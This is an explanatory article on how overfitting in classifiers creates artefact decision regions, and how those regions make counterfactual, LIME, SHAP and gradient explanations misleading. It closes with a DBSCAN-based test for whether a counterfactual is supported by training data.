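# How classifier overfitting produces misleading local explanations

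## Classifiers, overfitting and local explanations

A classifier is a function, usually learned from examples, that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applications, and hospitals use them to flag scans that may show a tumour. Many of these models are too complicated for anyone to read, so researchers have developed local explanations, which explain a single prediction by identifying the features that most influenced it or a change that would have reversed it. These explanations usually depend on the classifier's outputs for other inputs. If the classifier has fitted its training examples too closely, those outputs may reflect accidents of the fitting rather than patterns in the data, and the reader usually cannot tell.

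Suppose a bank's model refuses a £20,000 loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 and started a new job three months ago. The bank tells the applicant that an income of £45,000, with everything else unchanged, would have led to an offer. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) used the same two incomes to introduce this form of explanation. Suppose also that the bank's records hold forty people with a job that new and a loan that large, that the bank refused them all, and that none earned between £44,000 and £47,000. The model approves such applicants inside that gap and refuses them on either side. The advice is then accurate about the model, but the records contain no similar applicant who was approved. If the bank retrains the model next month on slightly different records, the new model might refuse throughout the gap, and an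 applicant who had found a better-paid job because of the advice would be refused again.

### Fitting, overfitting and interpolation

An application described by *d* numbers is a point in a *d*-dimensional input space. The classifier *f* must return a class for every point in that space, including the parts that no example came from. A decision region is a connected set of inputs to which *f* gives the same class, where "connected" means that a path can join any two points of the set without leaving it. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. One class may have several regions. In the loan example, approvals might consist of a large region of ordinary creditworthy applicants and a small island around £45,000. The island is an artefact region, which is a decision region that reflects how the model was built or fitted rather than a pattern in the data.

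Fitting a classifier *f* means adjusting it until its outputs agree well with the labels *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ of *n* training examples *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ. The training error is the share of those examples that *f* gets wrong. The test error is the same share for examples held out of the fitting, and it estimates how often *f* will err on new cases from the same source. A classifier overfits when it matches the peculiarities of the training set so closely that it performs worse on new data. Some decisions in the bank's records will be mistakes, and some apparent clusters will be coincidences. A flexible enough model can reproduce both, so that its training error keeps falling while its test error rises.

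A model interpolates when it fits every training label exactly, so its training error is zero. Such a model may or may not overfit. In large neural networks, test error can fall again as the model grows past the size at which it first interpolates, a pattern known as double descent.

Test error can fail to reflect flaws that matter for explanations, because test examples come from the same source as training examples and are rare or absent in the same places. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) illustrated this in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* with a two-dimensional version of the iris dataset, a standard collection of flower measurements from three species. They trained two classifiers on 80% of it: a random forest, which takes a vote among decision trees, and a support vector machine, which here draws a curved boundary based on similarity to the training examples. Both reached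 an accuracy of 0.78 on the remaining flowers. That figure did not show that the forest had placed a small square of one class inside the region of another, or that the support vector machine had assigned a class to a far corner of the space that held no training data.

### Four kinds of explanation

*Local Post-hoc Interpretability for Black-box Classifiers* (Laugel, 2020) distinguishes global explanations, which describe a model's whole behaviour, from local ones, which concern one prediction. Some models, such as short decision trees, can serve as their own explanations. Post-hoc explanations instead come from querying or analysing a model after training. The methods below are all post-hoc and local, and *x* is the input whose prediction they explain.

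A counterfactual explanation takes the classifier, the input *x* and a measure of distance, and returns a nearby input *x*′ that the classifier puts in a different class. The difference between *x*′ and *x* is the advice. Wachter and colleagues look for *x*′ by minimising

λ · (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′),

where *f* is the model's numerical output, *y*′ is the output wanted and *d* is the distance. They raise the weight λ step by step until the output comes close enough to *y*′. For the distance they recommend adding up the changes in all features after dividing each by that feature's typical spread in the data, which favours answers that alter only a few features. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, point out a gap between the theory and the practice of this method. The truly nearest counterfactual carries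 a guarantee, since everything closer to *x* must share its class. Practical algorithms only run a local search and return some point of another class that lies fairly close, which guarantees nothing about the points in between.

A local surrogate is a simple model fitted to the classifier's outputs around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the best-known method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME takes the classifier, the input *x*, a measure *D* of distance from *x*, and a maximum number of features *K*. It generates many altered inputs, 5,000 in one of the paper's timing examples, and runs the classifier on each. It weights each altered input by exp(−*D*²/σ²), which shrinks with distance at a rate set by the width σ. It then fits a linear model with at most *K* features to the weighted results and outputs those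 features and their coefficients. For text, the altered inputs are copies of the document with words deleted, and for images they are copies of the picture with patches greyed out. For tables of numbers, Laugel explains, LIME draws each feature from its own normal distribution, independently of the other features and of *x*, and relies on the weights alone to make the result local.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) produces a feature attribution, a score for each feature's contribution to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the scores from the Shapley value, a rule in cooperative game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The inputs are the model, *x*, and usually a background sample of other records. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output when the features in a set *S* keep their values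 from *x* and the remaining features vary. The score of feature *j* is then

φⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

with the sum running over all sets *S* that leave out *j*. In words, it is the change in output from fixing feature *j*, averaged over every order in which one could fix the features. Suppose a model with two features gives an average approval score of 0.6 and gives this applicant 0.2. Fixing only the applicant's income brings the average to 0.3, and fixing only the time in the job brings it to 0.4. Income then scores ½(−0.3 − 0.2) = −0.25 and time in the job ½(−0.2 − 0.1) = −0.15. The two add up to −0.4, the whole difference between this applicant and the average, as SHAP scores always do.

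The explanation depends heavily on how the remaining features vary. Lundberg and Lee define *v* using values that are plausible given the features already fixed, then simplify by treating the features as independent. Günther and colleagues report that this simplified version, called interventional SHAP, is mainly used because it is much easier to estimate. It fills in the remaining features with values from other records, even if the combination is implausible. For example, it can combine a 22-year-old's age with another person's thirty years of employment and include the model's output for that impossible applicant in the average.

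A gradient explanation gives the slope of a model's output at *x* with respect to each feature. A steep slope means the output is sensitive to that feature. The method needs a smooth numerical output, so it is useless for a single decision tree, whose output is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the boundaries. Two variants use slopes at points other than *x*. SmoothGrad averages the slopes over copies of *x* with random noise added, and Integrated Gradients accumulates them along a straight line from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to *x*.

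### Querying the model where there is no data

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved that LIME, the standard SHAP estimator, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and four other methods all fit a linear function to the model over some neighbourhood of *x*. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure misfit. Han and colleagues also proved that when the model is more complex than the explanation, an explanation accurate over one neighbourhood must fail over another. The explanation therefore depends partly on the choice of neighbourhood, and if the neighbourhood includes an artefact region, the fitted function can reflect the model's behaviour there. Counterfactual search does not fit a linear function, but it also depends on the model's outputs at points that the search generates.

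None of these procedures requires the queried points to resemble a training example. A construction that Günther and colleagues use in their proofs suggests that the plain gradient is no exception, although it concerns only the immediate surroundings of *x*. One can bend a smooth function in a tiny neighbourhood of *x* to change its slope there without changing its values at any finite set of other points. The training examples are such a set, so they do not determine the slope at *x* without some further restriction on the model.

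The first results of Wachter and colleagues show how odd the queried points can get. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then searched for the change that would give each student an average prediction. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search proposed grade-point averages of −1.6 and 8.4, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to about 4. Rescaling the distance brought the averages back to normal, and in a second experiment, on diabetes risk, they capped every variable at the range found in the training data. These repairs remove impossible values of single features but still allow combinations of ordinary values that no training example contains, as with the loan applicant at £45,000.

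Wachter and colleagues noted that image classifiers change their answer after alterations too small for a person to notice, apparently because the altered images lie just outside the space of real ones. They concluded that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a "possible world" as to be close. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) lists overfitting among the sources of unsatisfying counterfactuals and gives the example of a customer who learns that approval would require a negative income. That advice is obviously absurd, whereas a required income of £45,000 looks sensible.

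The explainer often cannot detect whether training examples lie near the points it queries. In the strict post-hoc setting that Laugel studies, it has no access to the model's internals or to any data. It can only submit inputs and record the outputs, and the classifier returns "approve" in the same form whether a hundred approved applicants surround a point or none do. This setting is useful because training records may be confidential and a bank can retrain its model without rebuilding the explainer. Many tools do use some data. LIME can take a dataset to set its sampling ranges, and SHAP commonly uses a background sample, but neither checks for nearby training examples before querying a point.

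This may do little harm to prediction. A classifier is supposed to generalise to inputs it was not fitted on, and if almost nobody applies from the gap around £45,000, errors there cost the bank almost nothing. But an explanation can lead applicants into the gap. Laugel and colleagues give the example of a physician using a diagnostic tool, for whom an explanation unsupported by any existing medical case would be useless and possibly dangerous. They call a counterfactual justified when a path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing the decision boundary.

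The problem is to tell when a model's behaviour at such inputs reflects the data and when it reflects the fitting procedure. Overfitting alone cannot explain the difference. The nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the single closest training example, so it reproduces every training label, including mistaken ones, and can overfit badly when there are many mistakes. Yet each of its decision regions contains a training example of its class, because a region consists of the points closest to one or more such examples. Laugel and colleagues drew on this case, and on logistic regression, whose two classes meet at one straight boundary, when they wrote that the link between overfitting and unsupported regions "is not obvious".

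## How a close fit creates isolated decision regions

Artefact regions arise in at least three ways. A noise island is a small region around a training example whose wrong or very unusual label the classifier has memorised. An empty pocket lies among the training examples but contains none labelled with the class the classifier predicts there. A remote region lies far from all the data. The patch of approvals around £45,000 in the loan example is an empty pocket, because the bank had approved nobody like that. If a clerk had once approved such an applicant by mistake and the model had reproduced the mistake, the patch would be a noise island.

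Laugel and colleagues trace artefacts to models that lack robustness and to models that must make predictions where they have no data. They leave out memorised errors because, as Laugel states, their definition of a justified counterfactual assumes that the training labels are right. A counterfactual inside a noise island connects to a training example whose label matches the prediction, so it counts as justified even if that label is wrong. A counterfactual in an empty pocket does not count as justified. One in a remote region is justified only if the region connects to training examples of its class, however distant they are.

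### Noise islands

The size of the region that an interpolating classifier gets wrong around a mislabelled example depends on the learning algorithm. In *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015) spread 400 training points over a square and randomly labelled 80 of them −1 and the rest +1. A point's position carried no information about its label, so the best rule was to predict +1 everywhere. They compared three classifiers that all reproduced the training labels. The nearest-neighbour classifier predicted −1 on 21% of the square, and a random forest of 500 trees did so on 6%. AdaBoost, which fits trees in sequence with extra weight on the examples that earlier trees got wrong and then takes a weighted vote, predicted −1 on 13%.

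The forest's islands are small because its trees differ in where they predict −1. A random forest grows each tree on a bootstrap sample, drawn from the training set with replacement, which leaves out any given example about 37% of the time. Each split also uses only a random subset of the features. Wyner and colleagues plotted six of the trees, and each one predicted −1 in thin strips running through the mislabelled points, but the strips ran in different places. The majority vote was −1 only where enough strips overlapped.

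Wyner and colleagues regard such a local fit as a strength, and for prediction they have a good case. One mislabelled example can shift the whole boundary of a logistic regression, but in an ensemble of deep trees it affects only a small patch. In a version with 20 features and 5,000 examples, 1,000 of which carried the minority label, AdaBoost differed from the best rule on only 8 of 10,000 new points after 1,000 rounds. Each memorised label still had its own patch, but the patches had become too small to noticeably affect test results. An applicant close to one of these patches could still receive a counterfactual that lies inside it.

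Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, proved that such patches can come close to every possible input while taking up almost none of the space. Their theorem applies to an interpolating classifier, which fits every training label exactly, when its predictions approach the best possible ones as the data grow and every input has some chance of an atypical label. The proof covers the input space with finitely many small balls. With enough training data, every ball very probably contains an example whose label differs from the best prediction, and the classifier repeats that label because it fits every training label. Every input therefore very probably has a memorised error within any fixed distance, however small, but the chance that a random new case falls on one shrinks towards zero as the data grow. *Fit without fear* (2021) compares the result to raisin bread,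 in which the raisins are the misclassified areas around noisy examples.

Belkin and colleagues connect this to the fact that random changes to an input seldom fool a neural network, while targeted optimisation fools it easily. Counterfactual search is also a targeted optimisation, so it is more likely than a random probe to end in an isolated region. How much this matters on real data is less clear. The theorem holds only in the limit, and the number of balls, and therefore the amount of data needed, grows exponentially with the number of features. Real labelling errors may also be less harmful than random ones. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) compared the two at equal error rates on two standard image collections, about 9% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-100. Random errors left models more vulnerable than human annotators' errors did to small changes chosen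 to fool them, presumably because people's mistakes are concentrated on ambiguous pictures.

### How a vote creates an empty pocket

An empty pocket can form without any labelling error. For example, a dataset might have two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that run from 0 to 1, and five correctly labelled examples: red at (0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8), and blue at (0.8, 0.5), (0.5, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.1). A forest of three trees takes a majority vote, and each tree places its splits midway between neighbouring values in its bootstrap sample.

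- Tree A's sample lacks (0.1, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.5). A single split separates the one remaining red example from the two blue ones, so the tree answers red when *x*₁ > 0.65.
- Tree B's sample lacks (0.8, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.8). By the same reasoning it answers red when *x*₂ > 0.65.
- Tree C's sample contains all five. It answers red in only two places: where *x*₁ > 0.65 and *x*₂ < 0.3, and where *x*₁ < 0.3 and *x*₂ > 0.45.

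| Input | Recorded label | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1) | red | red | blue | red | red |
| (0.1, 0.8) | red | blue | red | red | red |
| (0.8, 0.5) | blue | red | blue | blue | blue |
| (0.5, 0.8) | blue | blue | red | blue | blue |
| (0.1, 0.1) | blue | blue | blue | blue | blue |
| (0.8, 0.8) | none | red | red | blue | red |

The forest classifies all five examples correctly. The last row represents the corner where both features exceed 0.65, which the forest classifies as red although it contains no examples. A blue band, with *x*₂ between 0.3 and 0.65, lies directly below the corner, and a blue column, with *x*₁ between 0.3 and 0.65, lies directly to its left. Any path from the corner to a red example must cross one of them, so the corner is an unjustified region.

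Tree A's sample has no blue example on the right-hand side, so the tree predicts red for that whole side. Tree B does the same along the top, and in the top-right corner, where the two areas overlap, they outvote Tree C. Tree C alone would have no pocket, even though it fits the data most closely (Trees A and B each misclassify two of the five examples). The vote share doesn't distinguish the corner from the two red training examples, since all three are red by two votes to one.

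*Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2023) describes how a forest divides the input space. Each leaf, where a tree's sequence of splits ends, covers a box in that space. The forest divides the space into smaller boxes, here called cells, each of which is the overlap of one leaf from every tree. In the five-point example, the trees have two, two and five leaves, which allows up to 20 cells. Only eight exist, and five of those contain a training example. The red corner contains no example, although each of the three leaves that overlap there does: (0.8, 0.1) in Tree A, (0.1, 0.8) in Tree B and (0.8, 0.5) in Tree C. The other two empty cells do not create isolated regions, because they are blue and adjoin blue cells that contain data.

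In a realistic forest almost every cell is empty. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada counted the cells of random forests on several small datasets and passed a million after a handful of trees, whereas the cells that contain data can never outnumber the data points. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) notes that the number of cells can grow exponentially with the depth of the ensemble. The forest assigns a class even to the empty cells. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) proves that the cells cover the whole input space without overlapping, and that the prediction and the confidence are constant within each cell. Most empty cells presumably connect to data through neighbouring cells of the same class, as the two blue ones do. But there are so many empty cells that a few wrong votes in the same place are enough to cut one off from any data of its class.

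Boosting can produce a similar pattern. Wyner and colleagues consider 20 points on a 20 × 20 grid, each in its own row and column, with five labelled −1. If AdaBoost combines stumps, which are trees with a single split, its score is a function of *x*₁ plus a function of *x*₂. It can then predict −1 on all 25 squares where the column of a −1 point meets the row of a −1 point. Only five of those squares contain an example, and any of the other 20 that do not border one of these five, directly or through other −1 squares, are pockets. Deeper trees can fit the same five labels using only five squares, or 1.25% of the area, because they can capture interactions between the two features.

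The same vote that shrinks noise islands can therefore create empty pockets. Laugel and colleagues trained a forest of three trees on the half-moons dataset, which consists of two interlocking crescents of artificial points. The forest reached 98% accuracy on held-out points but still had a square red pocket in the middle of a blue region, with no red example inside the pocket. Three trees is unusually few for a forest, but Laugel and colleagues also found unjustified regions in forests of 200 trees.

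### Why some classifiers have no pockets

A classifier has no empty pockets if, from every input, there is a path to a correctly classified training example of the predicted class that doesn't cross the decision boundary. For a single decision tree, the path can be a straight line. The training algorithm only makes a split that leaves at least one example on each side, so every leaf contains training examples. The leaf predicts the most common label among them, so it classifies at least one correctly. Each leaf covers a box, so a straight line from any input in the leaf to that example stays inside the leaf, where the prediction is constant.

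The nearest-neighbour classifier also allows a straight line. Let *a* be the training example closest to an input *x*, let *b* be any other example, and let *z* be a point on the line from *x* to *a*. Since *b* is at least as far from *x* as *a* is, the triangle inequality gives

*d*(*z*, *b*) ≥ *d*(*x*, *b*) − *d*(*x*, *z*) ≥ *d*(*x*, *a*) − *d*(*x*, *z*) = *d*(*z*, *a*).

So *a* remains the closest example along the whole line, and the predicted class never changes. The points closer to *a* than to any other example form its Voronoi cell. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses Voronoi cells to describe this classifier.

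Logistic regression predicts one class where a weighted sum *w*·*x* + *b* is positive and the other where it is negative. The boundary is flat, so a straight line can join any two points on the same side without crossing it. Neither side therefore contains an unjustified region, provided the model classifies at least one example of each class correctly. If one class is rare and the features predict it poorly, the boundary can lie entirely beyond the data. The whole half-space on the far side is then an unjustified region, but it is remote from the examples rather than a pocket among them.

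None of these proofs limits overfitting. A fully grown tree gives a mislabelled example a leaf, and the nearest-neighbour classifier gives it a Voronoi cell, so both can have many noise islands. In another experiment, Wyner and colleagues drew 1,000 points from a square with a circle in it, where the best possible rule errs 10% of the time. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which cannot have an empty pocket, erred 20% of the time, while their forest and AdaBoost each erred about 13%.

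Letting several neighbours vote is a common way to reduce overfitting in a nearest-neighbour classifier. With three neighbours, each cell is the set of inputs that share the same three closest examples. *On the Structure of Higher Order Voronoi Cells* (2018) studies such cells for any number of neighbours. An ordinary Voronoi cell is guaranteed to contain the example that generated it, but a cell defined by three examples may contain none of them.

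Five training examples on a line are enough to produce an isolated pocket when a classifier predicts the majority colour of the three examples closest to an input. Suppose blue examples lie at 0, 1.2 and 4, and red ones at 1 and 3. For any input between 1.5 and 2.5, the closest three are at 1, 1.2 and 3, so the classifier predicts red. Below 1.5, the example at 0 replaces the one at 3, and above 2.5, the example at 4 replaces the one at 1, so the classifier predicts blue in both cases. The red region contains no training examples. Both red examples lie outside it, and the classifier gets them wrong because two of the three examples closest to each are blue (counting the example itself as one of the three).

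That classifier gets two of its five training examples wrong, so it does not fit them too closely. The effect does not depend on such a poor fit, either. Laugel found similar disconnected regions on the two-dimensional iris data with a classifier that used three neighbours and had an accuracy of 0.98.

### Gaussian kernels and remote regions

Classifiers that have no pockets can still have remote regions. The outermost leaves of a tree have no outer limit, so a tree whose highest split on income is at £43,000 treats incomes of £44,000 and £44 million the same. In logistic regression, the weighted sum keeps growing with distance from the boundary, so the model becomes more confident as inputs move away from it, even far beyond the data. In a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, the influence of the data fades with distance, so the model's score approaches a constant.

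Such a machine computes the score

*f*(*x*) = Σ αᵢ *y*ᵢ exp(−γ*d*ᵢ²) + *b*

and predicts a class from its sign. Here *d*ᵢ is the distance from *x* to training example *i*, *y*ᵢ is +1 or −1 according to that example's class, and αᵢ is a weight that training sets somewhere between 0 and a limit *C*. The examples with weights above 0 are the support vectors. The number *b*, the bias, is the same everywhere. The parameter γ controls how far each example's influence reaches. At a distance of 0.2, the kernel exp(−γ*d*²) equals exp(−0.04), or about 0.96, when γ is 1. When γ is 100 it equals exp(−4), or about 0.02. At a distance of 0.5 the two values are about 0.78 and 0.00000000001.

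Far enough from the data, every term of the sum is close to zero and the sign of the bias *b* decides the class. This happens for any γ, but a larger γ shortens the distance required. With γ = 1, an input has to be several units from every example before the bias decides its class. With γ = 100, a half-unit gap between two training examples is wide enough, so the bias can decide the class in the middle of the data without any support from nearby examples.

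Keerthi and Lin, in *Asymptotic Behaviors of Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernel*, showed that as the kernel narrows, if *C* is large enough, the bias approaches (*n*₁ − *n*₂)/*n* in favour of the larger class, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of examples in the larger and smaller classes and *n* is the total. The weights approach 2*n*₂/*n* for examples of the larger class and 2*n*₁/*n* for those of the smaller. With 60 blue examples and 40 red ones, the bias is 0.2 towards blue and each red example has a weight of 1.2. A red example far from all the others is then surrounded by a red region that extends to the distance *d* at which 1.2 · exp(−γ*d*²) falls to 0.2, which is about 0.13 for γ = 100. Everything outside the red regions is classified as blue, however far it is from the data.

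*RBF SVM parameters*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that once γ is too large, no choice of *C* can prevent overfitting. Keerthi and Lin give a more exact result for the limit of a narrow kernel. Lowering *C* below *n*₁/*n*, which is 0.6 in this example, removes the islands, but only because the SVM then assigns the entire space to the larger class. No value of *C* gives a sensible boundary in this limit.

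When the classes are nearly balanced, the bias is close to zero and its sign depends on chance in the sampling. With 41 blue examples and 39 red ones, the bias is 0.025 towards blue. A new sample with 39 blue and 41 red would reverse the sign, changing the predicted class from blue to red everywhere the examples do not reach.

A remote region of this kind is sometimes justified. In the narrow-kernel limit with two or more features, the blue background surrounds the red islands and contains the blue examples, so a path within the blue region connects even a very distant blue input to a blue example. This connection can break at moderate kernel widths. Suppose that a closed ring of red examples surrounds a cluster of blue ones, that the red examples are close enough for their influence to merge, and that the bias favours blue. The inside of the ring is then blue because of the data and the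 outside because of the bias, but every path between them crosses red.

Laugel gives an example using a support vector machine on the two-dimensional iris data, with *C* = 1 and γ = 100. In the scikit-learn guide, a search over many parameter values using all four iris measurements gave the best accuracy at the same *C* but with γ = 0.1, a thousand times smaller. In Laugel's plot, the boundary bends around individual groups of flowers. Laugel then chose a flower at the edge of the data and ran Growing Spheres, which samples points in ever wider shells around an input until the predicted class changes. It returned a counterfactual in an area without any flowers.

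## Testing whether a region is supported by training data

In two dimensions, a plot shows whether a counterfactual lies in an area without training examples. Such a plot is impossible with ten features, so Laugel and colleagues devised a test that implements their definition of a justified counterfactual. It samples the classifier's outputs around an input and links them to the training set.

### Paths and chains

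For Laugel and colleagues, a correctly classified training example *a* justifies a counterfactual *e* if some continuous path γ satisfies

γ(0) = *a*, γ(1) = *e*, and *f*(γ(*t*)) = *f*(*e*) for every *t* from 0 to 1.

The path connecting two points may be long and may bend, so the points need not be close. Closeness also doesn't guarantee that they are connected, because a strip of another class can lie between two nearby points of the same class. Laugel and colleagues therefore treat connectedness as a supplement to closeness in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*.

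Laugel argues that the path matters because the training data represent what the user already knows and trusts, and a path inside one decision region lets the user extend that trust from a known case *a* to the counterfactual *e*. The definition does not imply that *a* caused the prediction at *e*. Finding out which examples are responsible for a prediction would require changing their labels and retraining the model.

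A program cannot check the infinitely many points on a path, so Laugel and colleagues replace the path with an ε-chain, a finite sequence of inputs from *e* to *a* in which every input has the same predicted class and every step is shorter than a chosen distance ε. The inputs in between need not be training examples. An ε-chain is weaker evidence than a path because the class could change and change back within a single step, but the approximation improves as ε shrinks.

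DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm from 1996, can find these chains. It takes a set of points, a distance ε and a number, minPts. A point is a core point if at least minPts points, counting itself, lie within ε of it. Core points within ε of each other go into the same cluster. A point that is not core joins a cluster if it lies within ε of one of the cluster's core points, and otherwise it is an outlier. When minPts is 2, one neighbour makes a point core, so every point is either core or an outlier. Two points then share a cluster exactly when a path through points in the set connects them, with each step no longer than ε. If the set contains only inputs that *f* puts in the counterfactual's class, that path is an ε-chain. With a higher minPts, DBSCAN could break a chain where the points are sparse.

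The equivalence covers only chains of points that DBSCAN receives. DBSCAN can miss a chain that exists in the input space because no sample fell in the right place. *CARE* (2021), a method for generating counterfactuals, uses the same restatement, also with minPts = 2, and makes connectedness one of its search objectives.

### Local Risk Assessment

Local Risk Assessment (LRA) applies this idea to the region around one input *x*. It needs the classifier, the training set and a sample size *n*.

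1. Sort the correctly classified training examples of the other class by their distance from *x*, and call them *a*₀, *a*₁ and so on. Take the ball around *x* that just reaches *a*₀.
2. Draw *n* inputs uniformly from the ball, run the classifier on them and keep those with the same predicted class as *a*₀. These are the candidate counterfactuals.
3. Run DBSCAN on the candidates and *a*₀ together. Candidates in the same cluster as *a*₀ are justified, and the other clusters remain undecided.
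4. Draw *n* more inputs from the shell between the distance of *a*₀ and that of *a*₁. Keep those of the same class, cluster them with *a*₁, and merge clusters that come within ε of each other. An undecided cluster that now connects to a training example becomes justified. One that gained nothing from the shell must be fully enclosed, so it is unjustified.
5. Continue with the next shell until no cluster is undecided or the training examples run out. Any cluster that is still growing at that point counts as unjustified.

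The ball stops at *a*₀ because *a*₀ is a justified counterfactual, so a search for a close one can end there. The distance from *x* to *a*₀ is also an upper limit on the margin, since the straight line between them must cross the decision boundary. The shells are needed because a region can extend beyond the ball and contain a training example further out, or connect to *a*₀ by a path that leaves the ball. The rule for clusters that are still growing handles remote regions.

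LRA produces two scores from the candidates in the original ball. If *n*_J of them turn out to be justified and *n*_U unjustified, then

*S* = 1 if *n*_U > 0, and 0 otherwise;

*R* = *n*_U / (*n*_U + *n*_J).

*S* records whether the test found any unjustified candidate near *x*. *R* estimates how much of the counterfactual space in the ball is unjustified, by area in two dimensions and by volume in more. Both depend on random draws, so Laugel and colleagues average them over ten runs for each input, then over inputs.

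Laugel points out that a high average of *S* does not mean that the classifier has many unjustified regions, because one region can lie within reach of most of the inputs tested. *S* is also fragile, since one candidate that fails to connect to its neighbours changes it from 0 to 1 while hardly affecting *R*.

### The five-point example

The three-tree forest with five training examples is small enough to check the scores by hand. The example *x* = (0.5, 0.8) is blue, and the forest classifies it correctly. The nearest correctly classified red example is (0.1, 0.8), so the ball has a radius of 0.4 and an area of about 0.503.

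Two red areas lie partly inside the ball. One is on the left, where *x*₁ < 0.3 and *x*₂ > 0.65, and contains the red example at (0.1, 0.8). The other is the empty top-right corner, where both features exceed 0.65. The parts inside the ball have areas of about 0.078 on the left and 0.103 in the corner, so with *n* = 10,000, LRA would find roughly 1,550 candidates on the left and 2,050 in the corner.

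A blue column 0.35 wide separates the two groups. With this many samples, neighbouring candidates are so close together that ε comes out at roughly 0.01, and DBSCAN has no way to bridge the column. The corner is therefore undecided after the first round. The next shell extends to a distance of 0.76, where it reaches the other red example, at (0.8, 0.1). The corner cluster grows in this shell, but a blue band cuts it off from that example too. No red examples remain, so the corner is unjustified. The result is *S* = 1 and

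*R* = 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.078) ≈ 0.57.

This calculation uses the whole ball, which extends to *x*₂ = 1.2, although the features only run from 0 to 1. Restricting the samples to the unit square lowers *R* slightly, to 0.56.

*R* is the chance that a counterfactual picked uniformly from the ball would be unjustified, but real methods do not pick uniformly. The corner begins 0.15 from *x*, and the left area begins 0.2 from *x*. A method that returned the closest counterfactual would therefore always return one in the corner, even though a justified alternative lies only 0.05 further away. Laugel and colleagues assess particular methods with a related test that starts from the counterfactual the method returns.

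### Choosing ε and *n*

If ε is too large, a chain can step over a strip of another class and make an unjustified region look justified. If ε is too small for the density of the samples, a single region breaks into several clusters, and LRA may label some of them unjustified. Laugel and colleagues set ε to the largest distance between any sample and its nearest neighbour, so ε shrinks automatically as *n* grows.

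In the conference paper, the maximum covers all the samples in the ball, but in Laugel's thesis it covers only the candidates of the counterfactual class and *a*₀. The thesis version guarantees that *a*₀ has a neighbour within ε, as one would expect of a correctly classified example. However, one candidate far from the rest is then enough to make ε so large that DBSCAN puts everything in one cluster, and every candidate looks justified. Laugel gives this problem as a reason for running the procedure several times.

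Such a stray candidate may be the only sign of a small pocket. Suppose LRA used ten samples in the five-point example. There is a 10% chance that none would land in the corner, and a 26% chance that exactly one would. If exactly one did, its nearest red neighbour under the thesis rule would lie across the blue column, so ε would be at least 0.35 and the corner would almost always join the cluster of the training example at (0.1, 0.8). More than a third of ten-sample runs would therefore give *S* = 0. Averaging over runs would reveal the inconsistency, but it would also give too low a value of *R*.

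The rule can also produce false alarms, because it guarantees every candidate at least one neighbour but does not ensure that all the candidates in a region form one cluster. For instance, four candidates in the same region might form two close pairs with a wide gap between them.

The sampling determines ε, so *n* is the only setting left to choose. Laugel plotted *R* against *n* for four inputs from the half-moons dataset, running LRA ten times at each setting. *R* varied widely between runs when *n* was small. As *n* grew, *R* levelled off for all four inputs, though the sample size at which it did so depended on the input. Laugel recommends raising *n* until *R* stops changing. This is a sensible check, but *R* would also be stable if a pocket were too small for any of the samples to hit.

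Large samples slow LRA down. In the worst case DBSCAN compares every pair of points, so doubling *n* quadruples the number of comparisons. LRA repeats the clustering for each shell, so its worst-case running time is of order *pn*², where *p* is the number of training examples that could justify a candidate. However, most inputs in Laugel's experiments needed fewer than ten rounds, even when *p* was in the thousands. Laugel considers the running time acceptable because LRA is meant for diagnosing a classifier and does not have to run each time a customer asks for an explanation.

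A less visible problem is that *n* stays the same as the shells get larger. In the five-point example, the first shell has 2.6 times the area of the ball, so each sample has fewer than half as many neighbours within ε. The samples in a region that reaches a distant training example may then be too sparse to link the two, and LRA would report the region as unjustified. Laugel notes that *n* should increase with each shell but keeps it constant to avoid running out of memory.

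### Many features

These difficulties grow quickly with the number of features. For every point in the ball to have a sample within a tenth of the ball's radius, there must be at least 100 samples with two features and at least ten billion with ten. The shells also grow faster with more features. With ten, the shell between one radius and two has 1,023 times the volume of the ball, and the same *n* samples have to cover it.

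With 60 features and 10,000 samples, a typical sample's nearest neighbour is about as far away as the centre of the ball. A chain with steps that long provides little evidence about the classes in between. Laugel and colleagues present LRA as a test for low-dimensional data, but Laugel also applied it to a dataset on the popularity of news articles with nearly 60 features. The scores for such a dataset may depend on the sampling as much as on the classifier, and deserve less weight than those for half-moons.

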